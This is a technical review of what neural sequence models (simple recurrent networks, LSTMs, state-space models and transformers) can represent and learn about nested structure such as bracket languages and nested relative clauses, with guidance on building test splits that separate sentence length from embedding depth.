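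Under these conditions an LSTM can count. Each number *c* in its context changes as follows:

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ *u*ₜ

Here *f*ₜ is the forget gate, *i*ₜ is the gate for new input, and *u*ₜ is a new value between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, and *u*ₜ is 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, then *c* counts the open brackets. A simple recurrent network of Elman's type can't count without limit, because it squeezes every number in its state into the range from −1 to 1 at each step, and finite precision allows only a limited number of distinct values in that range. The same applies to the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simplified variant of the LSTM. But a simple recurrent network can count if it uses the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

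A recurrent network with a fixed number of units and a fixed number of bits in each cannot hold a stack of unlimited height. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, therefore asked how many units a network needs for *k* bracket types with at most *m* brackets open at once. They proved that O(*m* log *k*) hidden units suffice, so the number needed grows at most in proportion to *m* log *k*. Their construction keeps a stack in the hidden units, with a short binary code for each open bracket. It uses 6*m*⌈log₂ *k*⌉ − 2*m* units in a simple recurrent network and half as many in an LSTM, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

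With two bracket types and three open brackets, this comes to six LSTM units, which is enough to track agreement in the sentence about the cats. Remembering the nouns themselves takes more units. If each word in a vocabulary of 100,000 had its own bracket type, an LSTM would need 150 units for three open brackets. If it used a separate unit for each possible list, it would need about 10²⁰.

Hewitt and colleagues also proved that no recurrent method can do much better. There are *k*ᵐ possible lists of *m* open brackets, and a network must be in a different state for each list to close every bracket correctly. With *d* units of *p* bits each, it has at most 2ᵈᵖ states, so *d* must be at least (*m* log₂ *k*)/*p*.

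Weiss's counter seems to conflict with this only because the two groups mean different things by finite precision. Weiss and colleagues limit only the digits after the point, so a counter can grow without end. Hewitt and colleagues limit all the bits, so a device has finitely many states and can't count forever. Hewitt's assumption is strictly correct on real hardware, but a counter could reach very large numbers before the limit mattered.

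State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network. They update their state with a simpler formula, which lets a computer process a whole sequence in parallel during training:

*h*ₜ = *A*(*x*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*(*x*ₜ)

The gate *A* and the addition *B* depend on the current symbol, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on its previous state. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved that these models can count and can handle brackets of bounded depth with as little memory as any recurrent network. They use the same definition of finite precision as Weiss and colleagues. They also found that Mamba, the best-known model of this type, can't determine for strings of every length whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Its gates are never negative, so on a long run of 1s the state settles towards a fixed value instead of alternating. Agreement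 in relative clauses never depends on whether a number is odd or even, so this limit shouldn't affect the tests discussed here.

### What transformers can represent

A transformer has a record of every word, so the difficulty is finding the right noun. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and hard attention can't recognise correctly matched brackets at every length, even when there is only one type of bracket. Hard attention puts all the weight on the single best-matching word, a simplification that makes the mathematics easier.

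Hahn's proof fixes a small fraction of the symbols in a long string so that they receive nearly all the attention. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. For brackets, Hahn also makes the first fifth of the string all opening brackets and the last fifth all closing ones. The symbols in the middle still determine whether the string balances, but almost none of them affect the output, so the transformer must sometimes be wrong.

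This argument doesn't apply to aⁿbⁿ, because a transformer can recognise that language by finding the length of the string and then checking that the first half is all *a*s and the second half all *b*s. The transformer needs neither a counter nor a stack to do this, so success on aⁿbⁿ is poor evidence that it can handle nesting.

Hahn proved a weaker result for the soft attention that real transformers use, which spreads attention over many words. If one symbol other than the last changes in a string of length *n*, the final output changes by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. With two bracket types, changing a single early bracket can reverse which type has to close next, so on long strings the transformer can't give the right type a reliably high probability. The proof assumes that the model's weights stay fixed and that a smooth function turns the final state into probabilities.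 Hahn points out that for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length.

A limit on depth changes the result. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) constructed two transformers for brackets nested at most *D* deep. The first uses hard attention and *D* + 1 layers. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side, which matches the innermost remaining pairs. In the sentence about the cats, the first layer would match *boy* with *sees*, the second *dog* with *chases* and the third *cats* with *meow*, and the fourth would check that nothing is left unmatched.

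Their second transformer uses soft attention and needs only two layers, whatever the depth limit. The first layer counts each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1, then averages these values over the string so far. At position *i* this gives the current depth divided by *i*. Layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, removes the division by *i*, and the second layer then attends to the latest opening bracket at the same depth, which has to close next. Hahn's smoothness argument doesn't rule this out, because layer normalisation can magnify small differences more and more as strings get longer.

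Both constructions assume that each position is encoded as a fraction of the string's length, and that precision grows with the logarithm of that length. Yao and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer with less precision than this can't recognise brackets nested even two deep. Under these assumptions, each word's vector needs only about log *k* numbers per layer, whereas a recurrent network's state needs *m* log *k*.

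Hahn's theorem concerns nesting that deepens as the string grows. Nesting in English sentences doesn't do this, so the theorem doesn't predict failure on a long sentence with a few levels of nested relative clauses.

### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. The clearest evidence on whether it does comes from counting tasks, where the correct solution is simple and researchers can look for it inside the network.

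According to Gers and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, LSTMs were the first recurrent networks to learn aⁿbⁿcⁿ, in which three runs of symbols have equal length. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) describes such experiments as training an LSTM on values of *n* up to some threshold until it has fully learned the training set, then testing it on a wider range. In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber (2002) used an unusual training algorithm, and their networks handled values of *n* up to 1,000 or more after seeing only the ten shortest strings of aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

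Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on the same language with the usual method and values of *n* up to 50, and it was correct only up to *n* = 100. The two groups may have used somewhat different versions of the LSTM, but both versions can count, so training probably explains much of the difference between generalising to 100 times the largest *n* in training and generalising to only twice that value.

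Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on aⁿbⁿ up to *n* = 100, and it was correct up to *n* = 256. After that, it began to accept strings with one *b* too many. One number in its context clearly tracked the count, but slightly inaccurately, because the gates came close to 1 without reaching it. If, for example, each *a* adds 0.99 and each *b* subtracts 0.98, the count is off by 1 after 100 of each.

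Suzgun and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 strings of one bracket type, each up to 50 symbols long, and tested them on strings of 52 to 100 symbols. A string counted as correct only if the network identified the permitted next symbols at every position. In nine of ten runs the LSTM got every test string right, and in the tenth it missed one. They concluded that LSTMs can perform unbounded counting.

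El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the experiment and added strings of 1,000 symbols. None of their ten LSTMs got any of these strings right. This score of zero is misleading, because the first error came on average at about the 917th symbol, and the networks had learned something close to the right rule. On a string of 500 opening brackets followed by closing ones, most LSTMs went wrong shortly before the count should have returned to zero, which suggests that small errors in the count built up with length. Training for longer did not help.

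Suzgun and colleagues got a very different result with two bracket types. The median LSTM got 0.20 per cent of the longer strings right. They compared this with a shuffled language that has the same brackets, in which each type has to balance separately but the two can overlap, as in ( { ) }. The median score was 99.35 per cent on that language, which needs only two counters, so the contrast isolates the first language's need for a stack.

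But the 0.20 per cent does not show a failure of length generalisation, because the median LSTM got only 36 per cent of its *training* strings right. It also had just four hidden units. Hewitt's formula guarantees that four LSTM units are enough for two open brackets at once, but a string of 50 symbols can have 25. A larger network might have done much better. In a preliminary experiment, Hewitt and colleagues gave LSTMs the number of units that their theory recommends for bounded nesting, and these networks generalised well.

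Adding memory also helps. In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks with an external memory to recognise up to six bracket types. The networks learned to use the memory as a stack.

Small design choices can have large effects on transformers. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) report that a transformer reached 58.82 per cent accuracy on long strings with two bracket types when each string began with a special start symbol, but failed completely without it. Yao's two-layer construction may explain why. When no bracket is open, the second layer needs something else to attend to, and the start symbol provides it.

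Positional encoding matters even more. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 700 symbols, with eight bracket types and at most ten open brackets, and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols with the same depth limit. With two or more layers, all three encodings they tried gave nearly perfect results at the training lengths. On the longer strings, only an encoding that used a single number rising steadily with position remained nearly perfect, while learned encodings and the sine and cosine waves of the original transformer did not generalise. The failure came from unfamiliar positions, since the same architecture succeeded when only the encoding changed. The single-number encoding was slightly worse on ordinary text, with a loss of 1.55 on Wikipedia articles against 1.31 for learned encodings.

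Delétang and colleagues also attribute their transformers' failures to positional encodings. They tried five encodings and found that first-layer activity on strings of 150 symbols was very different from activity on strings of 40. But their reversal task is also difficult because a network must retain all 500 symbols to reverse a string of 500, so depth increases with length. In Yao's experiment the strings got longer but no deeper, so the two results are compatible. Only Yao's strings resemble long English sentences. Researchers have since developed theories of which tasks a trained transformer can perform at every length.

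By Hewitt's formula, 68 units are enough for a simple recurrent network to keep track of whether each of 17 open nouns is singular or plural, which corresponds to embedding depth 16. Elman's 70-unit network began to lose track of depth after about three levels. The comparison is rough because his network also had to learn which verbs take objects, but a shortage of units doesn't seem to explain such an early decline. More likely, training found a less economical code than the best available.

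Even a built-in stack doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise to deeper nesting. In Lakretz and colleagues' experiment on nested agreement, recurrent networks with stacks, like the LSTMs, handled subject-verb dependencies longer than any in training but did not reliably handle deeper nesting.

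## Separating sentence length from embedding depth

Each extra clause in a sentence like *The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed* also makes the sentence longer. If a training set contains such sentences only up to depth 2, the longest has eleven words, while a test sentence of depth 3 has fifteen. If a network fails on the test sentence, the cause could be the third nested clause, the unfamiliar length, or the distance between *cat* and *meowed*, which are now separated by twelve words instead of eight.

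The remedy is to include some shallow sentences that are as long as the nested ones. *The cat that the tired little old grey dog chased meowed* has depth 1, but it has eleven words, with eight between *cat* and *meowed*, as in the depth-2 sentence. If a network reliably gets sentences like this right and the nested ones wrong, neither length nor distance can be the reason. Lakretz and colleagues built their invented language on this principle.

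### One probability for nesting and one for padding

Their grammar has three main rules, with the probability of each option in brackets:

- S → NP VP (1 − *p*₁) | NP S VP (*p*₁)
- NP → N (1 − *p*₂) | A NP (*p*₂)
- VP → V (1 − *p*₂) | A VP (*p*₂)

N and V are noun-like and verb-like words. Each is singular or plural, and each verb has to agree in number with the noun of its own clause. A is a padding word with no number. There are five words of each kind, all equally likely. The option NP S VP places a whole sentence between a subject and its verb, as in *the cat the dog chased meowed*. Raising *p*₁ therefore adds nesting, while raising *p*₂ adds length without depth.

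One sentence from the grammar is *a₃ a₂ n₅ a₁ n₁ a₂ a₄ v₃ a₄ v₂*, where the subscripts only identify the words. The singular noun *n₅* belongs to the last verb, *v₂*, and the plural noun *n₁* belongs to *v₃*. The sentence has ten words and embedding depth 1.

Lakretz and colleagues set each probability to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, which gave nine training sets of one million words each. They also cut off sentence length and depth at the 95th percentile. The grammar produces a sentence deeper than *k* with probability *p*₁ᵏ⁺¹, so the depth limit is the smallest *k* for which this is at most 0.05.

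| Nesting probability *p*₁ | Implied depth limit | Noun-verb pairs at the limit | Sentences that would have been deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 3.1% |

In a set of this size, 3.1 per cent is thousands of sentences. The clipping makes the limit exact, but it also gives the network some evidence that the language has nothing beyond that limit.

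The same arithmetic gives a limit of four padding words in a row when *p*₂ is 0.5. Lakretz and colleagues report a longest spacing of 16 in training when both probabilities are 0.5, so they may have measured spacing differently, perhaps as the whole distance between a noun and its verb.

### Sentences of equal length

The test sentences are more regular. Each has *d* noun-verb pairs and exactly *s* padding words in every slot: before the first noun, between neighbouring nouns and verbs, and after the last verb. The embedding depth is *d* − 1, and the length is

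2*d* + (2*d* + 1)*s*

This equals (2*d* + 1)(*s* + 1) − 1, so a tester can find sentences of equal length and different depth by factoring the length plus one. The factors of 15 give two kinds of 14-word sentence, and those of 45 give four kinds of 44-word sentence.

| Words | Embedding depth | Pairs (*d*) | Padding per slot (*s*) | Words between the first noun and its verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
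| 14 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 44 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 44 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| 44 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 34 |
| 44 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 38 |

The paper has a misprint, so anyone who reuses the design should count the pairs. Its example for *d* = 3 and *s* = 2 has two pairs and 14 words, but three pairs would take 20. The example is almost certainly the mistake, because captions elsewhere in the paper describe *d* = 1 as a single dependency and *d* = 3 as three.

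As the last column shows, sentences of equal length can have different distances between noun and verb. Uneven padding can make the distances equal. For example, a sentence with one noun and its verb, eight padding words between them and two at each end has 14 words, and its noun and verb are in the same positions as the outer pair of the 14-word nested sentence. Lakretz and colleagues used only even padding, but their range of spacings allows a comparison at equal distance.

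### Longer dependencies but not deeper ones

Lakretz and colleagues tested one to ten pairs with spacings of 1 to 16 and 32, which made 170 test sets of 1,000 sentences each. They trained six kinds of recurrent network to predict the next word. Three were the simple recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU. The other three were designed to help with nesting: a simple recurrent network with a stack, an LSTM with a stack, and the ordered-neurons LSTM, which encourages some units to hold information for longer than others. Just before each verb, they compared the probabilities the network gave to the verb's correct and incorrect forms.

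With a single pair, most of the LSTMs handled longer spacings than any in training. The one trained with both probabilities at 0.5 saw spacings of at most 16 in training and handled spacings up to 32. The LSTMs did poorly on sentences more deeply nested than those in training, beating chance only in some cases. The other five kinds of network also generalised to longer dependencies but not systematically to deeper nesting. The LSTM with a stack did best, with nearly perfect results within the training limits. It handled longer dependencies up to embedding depth 2 but failed to generalise to greater depth.

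Sentence length can't explain the LSTM's failure on deeply embedded sentences. When trained with both probabilities at 0.5, it handled 98-word sentences with one pair and a spacing of 32, but did poorly on the middle verbs of 38-word sentences with six pairs and a spacing of 2. The distance between noun and verb can't explain the failure either, because every middle verb in the shorter sentences is closer to its noun than the 32 words that separate the pair in the longer ones.

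A shortage of units also seems unlikely. By Hewitt's formula, 20 LSTM units are enough to store whether each of ten open nouns is singular or plural, and Lakretz and colleagues tried up to 32 units per layer.

But the LSTMs' accuracy was already fairly low at some combinations of depth and spacing within the training limits, so some of their errors were not failures of generalisation. Their accuracy also fell faster with increased spacing in deeper sentences. Lakretz and colleagues had chosen these networks for their low perplexity, which evidently didn't guarantee correct agreement. The LSTM with a stack was already accurate at the familiar depths, so it is better evidence of a specific problem with new ones.

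### Inner, middle and outermost verbs

An average over all the verbs in a sentence can make a network look better at nesting than it is. Suppose a network gets the innermost and outermost verbs right and guesses the rest with 50 per cent accuracy. It would average 83 per cent on sentences with three verbs and still 64 per cent on sentences with seven.

The real networks came fairly close to this. Most LSTMs did well on the innermost verb, or the first few verbs, even in sentences much deeper than those in training. Lakretz and colleagues call this a recency effect, since these verbs belong to the most recent nouns. The LSTM trained with both probabilities at 0.5 also did well on the last verb in sentences with more than five pairs, which they call a primacy effect. The networks with stacks and the ordered-neurons LSTM also showed both effects. People who memorise lists also tend to recall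 the first and last items best, and the missing-verb illusion arises when the middle verb is left out.

Lakretz and colleagues removed this LSTM's units one at a time (ablation) to find out where it stored the nouns' number. The table lists the units whose removal brought accuracy close to or below chance when the noun the verb agrees with was singular. Verb 1 is the innermost, and the spacing is 2 throughout.

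| Embedding depth | Verb 1 | Verb 2 | Verb 3 | Verb 4 | Verb 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | | | |
| 1 | none | 23 | | | |
| 2 | none | 23 | 23 | | |
| 3 | none | none | 23 | 4, 23 | |
| 4 | none | none | 23 | 4, 23, 26 | 23 |

No single unit was essential for the innermost verb, probably because several units store the latest noun's number, as in networks trained on natural text. The outer verbs depended heavily on unit 23. Removing it did much less harm when the noun was plural, which suggests the network defaults to plural forms without it. For plural nouns, removing any one unit did not have such a large effect until depth 4, where units 5, 6, 7 and 12 became important.

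At depth 2, unit 23 encoded the grammatical number of all three nouns. Just before the innermost verb, its activity varied most clearly with the number of the third noun, and less with the numbers of the first two. Before the middle verb it varied most clearly with the number of the second noun, and before the last verb with that of the first. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that storing information at several scales like this may be a general way for a neural network to implement a stack.

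The scheme that Weiss and colleagues describe for keeping a stack in one number is an exact version of such a code. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, give the rules for both operations, where *v* is the stored number and *I* is 0 for a singular noun and 1 for a plural one:

push: *v* → *v*/4 + *I*/2 + 1/4

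pop: *v* → 4*v* − 2*I* − 1

For the nouns *cats*, *dog* and *boy*, *v* goes from 0 to 0.75, then 0.4375, then about 0.359. With *cat* in place of *cats*, it goes to 0.25, then 0.3125, then about 0.328. Whether the first noun is singular or plural changes *v* by 0.5 after the first push, 0.125 after the second and about 0.031 after the third. Each pop multiplies the difference by four, so the information is available again when the network has to use it. Precision runs out after a certain number of pushes, so a network with this code would fail on deeply embedded sentences despite having the right rule.

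The primacy effect counts against this explanation for the LSTM. The code stores the oldest noun at the smallest scale, so a loss of precision should cause errors on the outermost verb first, but the LSTM did worse on the middle verbs. It seems to have retained the first noun in some separate way, which also had limits. At depth 1 with a spacing of 12, in a 64-word sentence, unit 23 no longer clearly distinguished a singular first noun from a plural one by the time that noun's verb was due. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that their networks learned to process limited nesting without learning a systematic recursive rule. The pattern of errors across the verbs is the best support for this conclusion.

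### The same separation in brackets and formulas

Longer strings of brackets tend to be deeper, so a bracket test also confounds length with depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on longer ones, first with no depth limit and then with a limit of ten brackets open at once in both training and testing. The table gives the percentage of strings on which each network made no errors, averaged over its five best settings.

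| Network | Bracket types | 52–100 symbols, any depth | 52–100 symbols, limited depth | 102–150 symbols, limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 | 75.1 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 50.7 | 95.1 | 87.0 |
| Transformer | 2 | 21.8 | 92.1 | 36.3 |
| Transformer | 4 | 36.6 | 49.3 | 5.6 |

Most of the LSTM's apparent difficulty with longer strings came from their deeper nesting. The transformer still failed on the longest strings when depth was limited, which Bhattamishra and colleagues attribute to positional encodings it had not been trained on. They then kept strings within 100 symbols, trained both networks on depths up to 15 and tested them on greater depths. Both networks got gradually worse as depth increased, but the transformer did better than the LSTM. A test that increased length and depth together would have made the transformer look worse at nesting than the LSTM.

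Keeping every string the same length rules out unfamiliar length as a cause of errors. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, used only strings of 100 brackets. They trained LSTMs on examples with odd depths and tested them on the even depths in between. With ten hidden units, the error rate was on average 5.9 times as high on the new depths as on the familiar ones. It was higher even though the new depths were within the training range, so the networks had apparently learned something about particular depths instead of a rule that covers all of them.

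A stack helped a transformer handle deeper nesting than it had seen in training. In *Pushdown Layers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on strings with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. One transformer was ordinary, and the other kept a record of nesting depth that was updated like a stack. On strings with 15 to 50 levels, the ordinary transformer chose the correct closing bracket 40.6 per cent of the time and the one with the stack-like record 68.3 per cent. When the matching bracket was 300 symbols away, the scores were 14.1 and 42.9 per cent. Training had shown these networks which brackets belong together. The networks of Lakretz and colleagues had to learn how to use their stacks from next-word prediction alone, which may be why the stacks did not help them.

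Arithmetic expressions give the sharpest contrast between length and depth. Wei (2026, *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*) trained a transformer to judge whether expressions of up to twelve symbols were well formed. It correctly judged every unnested 1,000-symbol expression in the test but always misjudged *((id))*, which has five symbols (*id* is one symbol, standing for a number).

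Length clearly didn't cause this error. The transformer scored zero, which is worse than guessing, because it had learned to reject doubled brackets. The training data may have encouraged this, since few of the well-formed examples had such nesting and mismatched brackets were one of the four kinds of ill-formed example. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) avoids ill-formed examples because it is hard to write ones that leave no shortcut. Its models instead predict every symbol that could legally come next, in strings whose nesting depth is limited to four, to eight or not at all, regardless of their length.

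When Wei made about 30 per cent of the training examples nested, at depths 2 to 4, the transformer could handle depth 7, but its accuracy on long unnested expressions fell to between 74 and 82 per cent. Reporting only one of these scores would have hidden either the gain or the loss.

*Unraveling Syntax* tested a small transformer on contexts lengthened with either completed bracket pairs or more open brackets. The comparison was fair because the correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in both cases. The model's error stayed low with completed pairs but grew with more open brackets.

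A summary statistic can still exaggerate the difference between the effects of depth and length. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) trained a transformer to evaluate logical formulas with up to five operators (AND, OR and NOT) and tested it on a grid of lengths and depths. The average correlation with accuracy was −0.92 for depth and −0.21 for length, which the paper takes as evidence that depth is by far the greater challenge. But length also mattered a good deal. Among formulas with four levels, accuracy fell from 100 per cent with five operators to 70 per cent with seven, then fluctuated as formulas grew longer, which made the correlation with length weak. Depth did matter at equal length: accuracy on formulas with six operators was 86 per cent at four levels and 64 per cent at six. However, the grid contains no formula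 that is deeper than the training formulas without also being longer, because six levels need at least six operators.

### A checklist for a split

A split is the division of sentences into training and test sets. To separate length from depth, a tester can work through these steps in order:

1. Check the vocabulary. Every word in the test set should also occur in training, in the same grammatical roles and about as often. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) states a similar principle: the basic elements should be distributed as similarly as possible in the two sets, while their combinations should differ as much as possible. Otherwise an error on a nested sentence may only reflect an unfamiliar noun.

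2. Record the maximum length and depth of the training set, counted from the actual sentences and not inferred from the grammar's settings. Record the longest distance between a noun and its verb as well. The longest training sentences should be shallow and at least as long as the deepest test sentences. If they are too short, the tester can add padding words or join sentences together, as Wu, Manning and Potts did in *ReCOGS* (2023).

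3. Build matched controls. Each deeper test sentence needs a partner of the same length at a familiar depth, preferably with the outermost noun and verb in the same positions. A second test set should increase length and leave depth alone. The network should also do well on new sentences within the training limits, because otherwise its errors at greater depth say little about generalisation.

4. Score each verb separately at each depth, and report singular and plural nouns separately too. If accuracy falls steadily from the innermost verb to the outermost, instead of dipping in the middle, a gradual loss of stored information is the likely cause.

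5. Train the same network several times with different random seeds, which set its starting weights and often the order of its training examples. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), the accuracy of one type of recurrent network on new structures ranged from 17 to 90 per cent depending on the seed. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers with 50 seeds on turning statements into questions. All of them were perfect on familiar kinds of sentence. On new kinds, with some mixtures of training data, the runs that settled on a rule scored close to either 0 or 100 per cent. The tester should therefore report every run, since an average of 50 per cent could come from networks that all guess or from two groups that have learned opposite rules.

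## Training small language models on invented languages

Researchers who invent a language can control which sentences a network is trained on. Real languages differ in vocabulary and subject matter as well as grammar, so if a network does better on Japanese text than on English, word order may not be the reason. El-Naggar and colleagues therefore invented 96 languages with the same words and constructions but different word orders. In October 2025 they reported training small language models on short sentences from each language and testing them on longer ones, including some with nested relative clauses.

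The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models generalise to longer sentences more easily in word orders that are common among the world's languages. The experiment also bears on whether the models learned a recursive rule, though the test sentences could have provided more evidence about this than the published results do.

### Ninety-six word orders from one set of rules

In a categorial grammar, nearly all the grammatical information is in the dictionary. Each word has a category that specifies what it combines with, on which side, and what the result is. A word of category X/Y combines with a Y on its right to form an X, and a word of category X\Y combines with a Y on its left to form an X. The English verb *promised* has the category (S\NP)/NP, so it takes an object on its right and then a subject on its left to form a sentence. Reversing a slash changes the word order, so a verb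 of category (S/NP)/NP would come before both its object and its subject.

Object relative clauses need a further operation. In *fruits which John promised*, the verb has a subject but no object, although its category calls for the object first. Permutation changes the order in which a word takes its partners, but not the side on which it takes them:

1. *promised* changes from (S\NP)/NP to (S/NP)\NP.
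2. It combines with *John* on its left to form S/NP, a sentence that lacks an object on its right.
3. *which* has the category (NP\NP)/(S/NP), so it combines with *John promised* to form NP\NP.
4. *which John promised* combines with *fruits* on its left to form a noun phrase.

Another operation, composition, joins X/Y and Y/Z to form X/Z. It lets the missing object belong to a more distant clause. In *John said that Mary ate*, *that* is C/S, where C is a complement clause, and *Mary ate* is S/NP, so together they form C/NP. *John said* is S/C, so the whole string is S/NP. This is the same category as *John promised*, so *which* can combine with it in the same way. Adding more complement clauses would not change the category, so the grammar produces an unbounded dependency without a special rule.

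Seven two-way switches set the word order. Three control the order of subject and verb, object and verb, and subject and object. The other four control the positions of adjectives, prepositions, *that* and the relative pronoun. In *GCG-Based Artificial Languages for Evaluating Inductive Biases of Neural Language Models*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) explain that when the subject and object are on opposite sides of the verb, the first two switches already determine their order. That leaves six basic orders and four free switches, which give 6 × 2⁴ = 96 languages instead of 2⁷ = 128. An earlier set of 64 languages by Jennifer White and Ryan Cotterell used rewrite rules that kept the verb and its object together, so it could not include languages with verb-subject-object order.

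The marker *ga* follows every subject, and *o* follows every object. The program that fills in the sentences picks each word at random from its category. This produces nonsense such as *fluffy soft and intelligent mango ga controls owl o*, so meaning gives no clue to who did what.

The languages have no number agreement, however, so a network could predict when a verb is due by counting, without remembering the nouns in order.

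### What fits into eight words

El-Naggar and colleagues found the possible sentence patterns by listing sequences of word categories up to ten words long and keeping those that a parser accepted. They trained the models on 80,000 sentences per language, with equal numbers of each length from three to eight words. They tested the models on three sets of 20,000 new sentences each. Sentences in the short set had three to eight words, those in the medium set had nine or ten, and those in the long set had eleven to twenty. Every word in the test sets also occurred in training.

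The markers count as words, so the shortest sentence has three, as in *fruits ga walk*. Each nested clause adds at least four more, whether it is a relative clause (*which John ga promised*) or a complement clause. A sentence therefore needs at least seven words to reach embedding depth 1 and eleven to reach depth 2. No sentence in the training set or the medium set goes beyond depth 1, so the medium set tests length generalisation without new depth.

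The eight-word limit also meant that every training sentence with a relative clause had an intransitive main verb. A subject with a relative clause takes up six words, as in *fruits ga which John ga promised*. An intransitive main verb brings the total to seven, but a transitive verb with a marked object brings it to nine. The medium set includes sentences with transitive main verbs, such as *fruits ga which John ga promised received wall o*, so some of its sentences are new in structure as well as length.

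El-Naggar and colleagues trained three kinds of network on each language, using three random seeds for each combination. The simple recurrent network had 49,000 weights, the transformer 462,000 and the LSTM 3.5 million. Unfamiliar positions are unlikely to have caused the transformer's errors. With the settings listed in the appendix, the training software joins sentences into blocks of 128 words, so the transformer was trained on positions far beyond the eighth.

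### Perplexity on longer sentences

The table gives the average perplexity over all 96 languages. The brackets show the lowest and highest averages among the six basic word orders.

| Network | 3–8 words | 9–10 words | 11–20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 40.3 (39.7–41.0) | 68.4 (66.7–69.6) | 103.5 (91.8–118.0) |
| LSTM | 38.7 (38.4–39.1) | 92.3 (85.9–97.9) | 171.3 (131.9–207.5) |
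| Transformer | 42.4 (41.6–43.3) | 65.0 (63.5–66.1) | 101.5 (97.9–107.6) |

The LSTM did best on sentences of familiar length and by far the worst on longer ones. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits needed to encode each word using the network's predictions. For the LSTM, this was 5.27 bits on the short set, 6.53 on the medium set and 7.42 on the long set, so the long set needed about 2.15 more bits per word than the short set.

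Part of this increase could be unavoidable. Three-word sentences have very few possible patterns, whereas sentences of eleven to twenty words have millions, so the longer sentences might be harder to predict even for a model that had learned the grammar perfectly. No model can predict a randomly chosen noun either, so high perplexity alone doesn't show that a model has learned the grammar poorly.

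With a known grammar, a tester can calculate how much of the perplexity is unavoidable. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) does this for a language generated by rewrite rules with known probabilities, and obtains an exact lower bound for any model's perplexity. The calculation should be fairly simple for El-Naggar's languages, because each word belongs to only one category. The best possible prediction for a word *w* of category *c* is

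P(*w*) = (share of the patterns matching the sentence so far that continue with *c*) / (number of words in *c*)

where each pattern counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the test set. El-Naggar and colleagues don't report such a bound. But all three networks faced the same sentences, so the differences between them can't come from the sentences alone. On the long set, the LSTM needed 0.76 bits per word more than the transformer, and at least that much of its cost was avoidable.

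The avoidable part still might not come from poor handling of relative clauses. No training sentence had more than eight words. Suppose the LSTM had learned this and gave the ninth word of a ten-word sentence a thousandth of the probability it would otherwise have given. That would add about 10 bits to the loss on that word. The average loss over the eleven predictions (ten words and the end of the sentence) would rise by 0.9 bits, which would raise the perplexity from 38.7 to about 73. This increase would come from correctly learning the length limit of the training sentences, and the LSTM's rule for relative clauses could still be perfectly good. Reporting the loss at each position in the sentence would show whether something like this happened.

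### Minimal pairs give a different ranking

El-Naggar and colleagues also tested the networks on minimal pairs made from the medium set, with 500 pairs of each type per language. In the first type, they swapped a subject marker for an object marker or the reverse. In the second, they replaced a transitive verb with an intransitive one, as in *scooter ga which green machine ga evolves walk*, where *evolves* can't take *scooter* as its object. The two sentences in a pair are the same length, so any penalty for unexpected length should largely cancel out.

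| Network | Perplexity, medium set | Case-marker accuracy | Verb-type accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 68.4 | 97.4% | 77.4% |
| LSTM | 92.3 | 97.2% | 85.1% |
| Transformer | 65.0 | 97.7% | 81.0% |

The LSTM had by far the worst perplexity on these sentences but the best verb-type accuracy, so its poor perplexity is weak evidence that it generalised the grammar less well than the other two.

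All three networks scored well above chance (50 per cent) on sentences longer than any in training. This is the study's best evidence of length generalisation, although the case-marker pairs may be quite easy. In the English-like language, for example, an object marker can only follow a noun that comes after a verb, and a network could learn this without tracking clauses.

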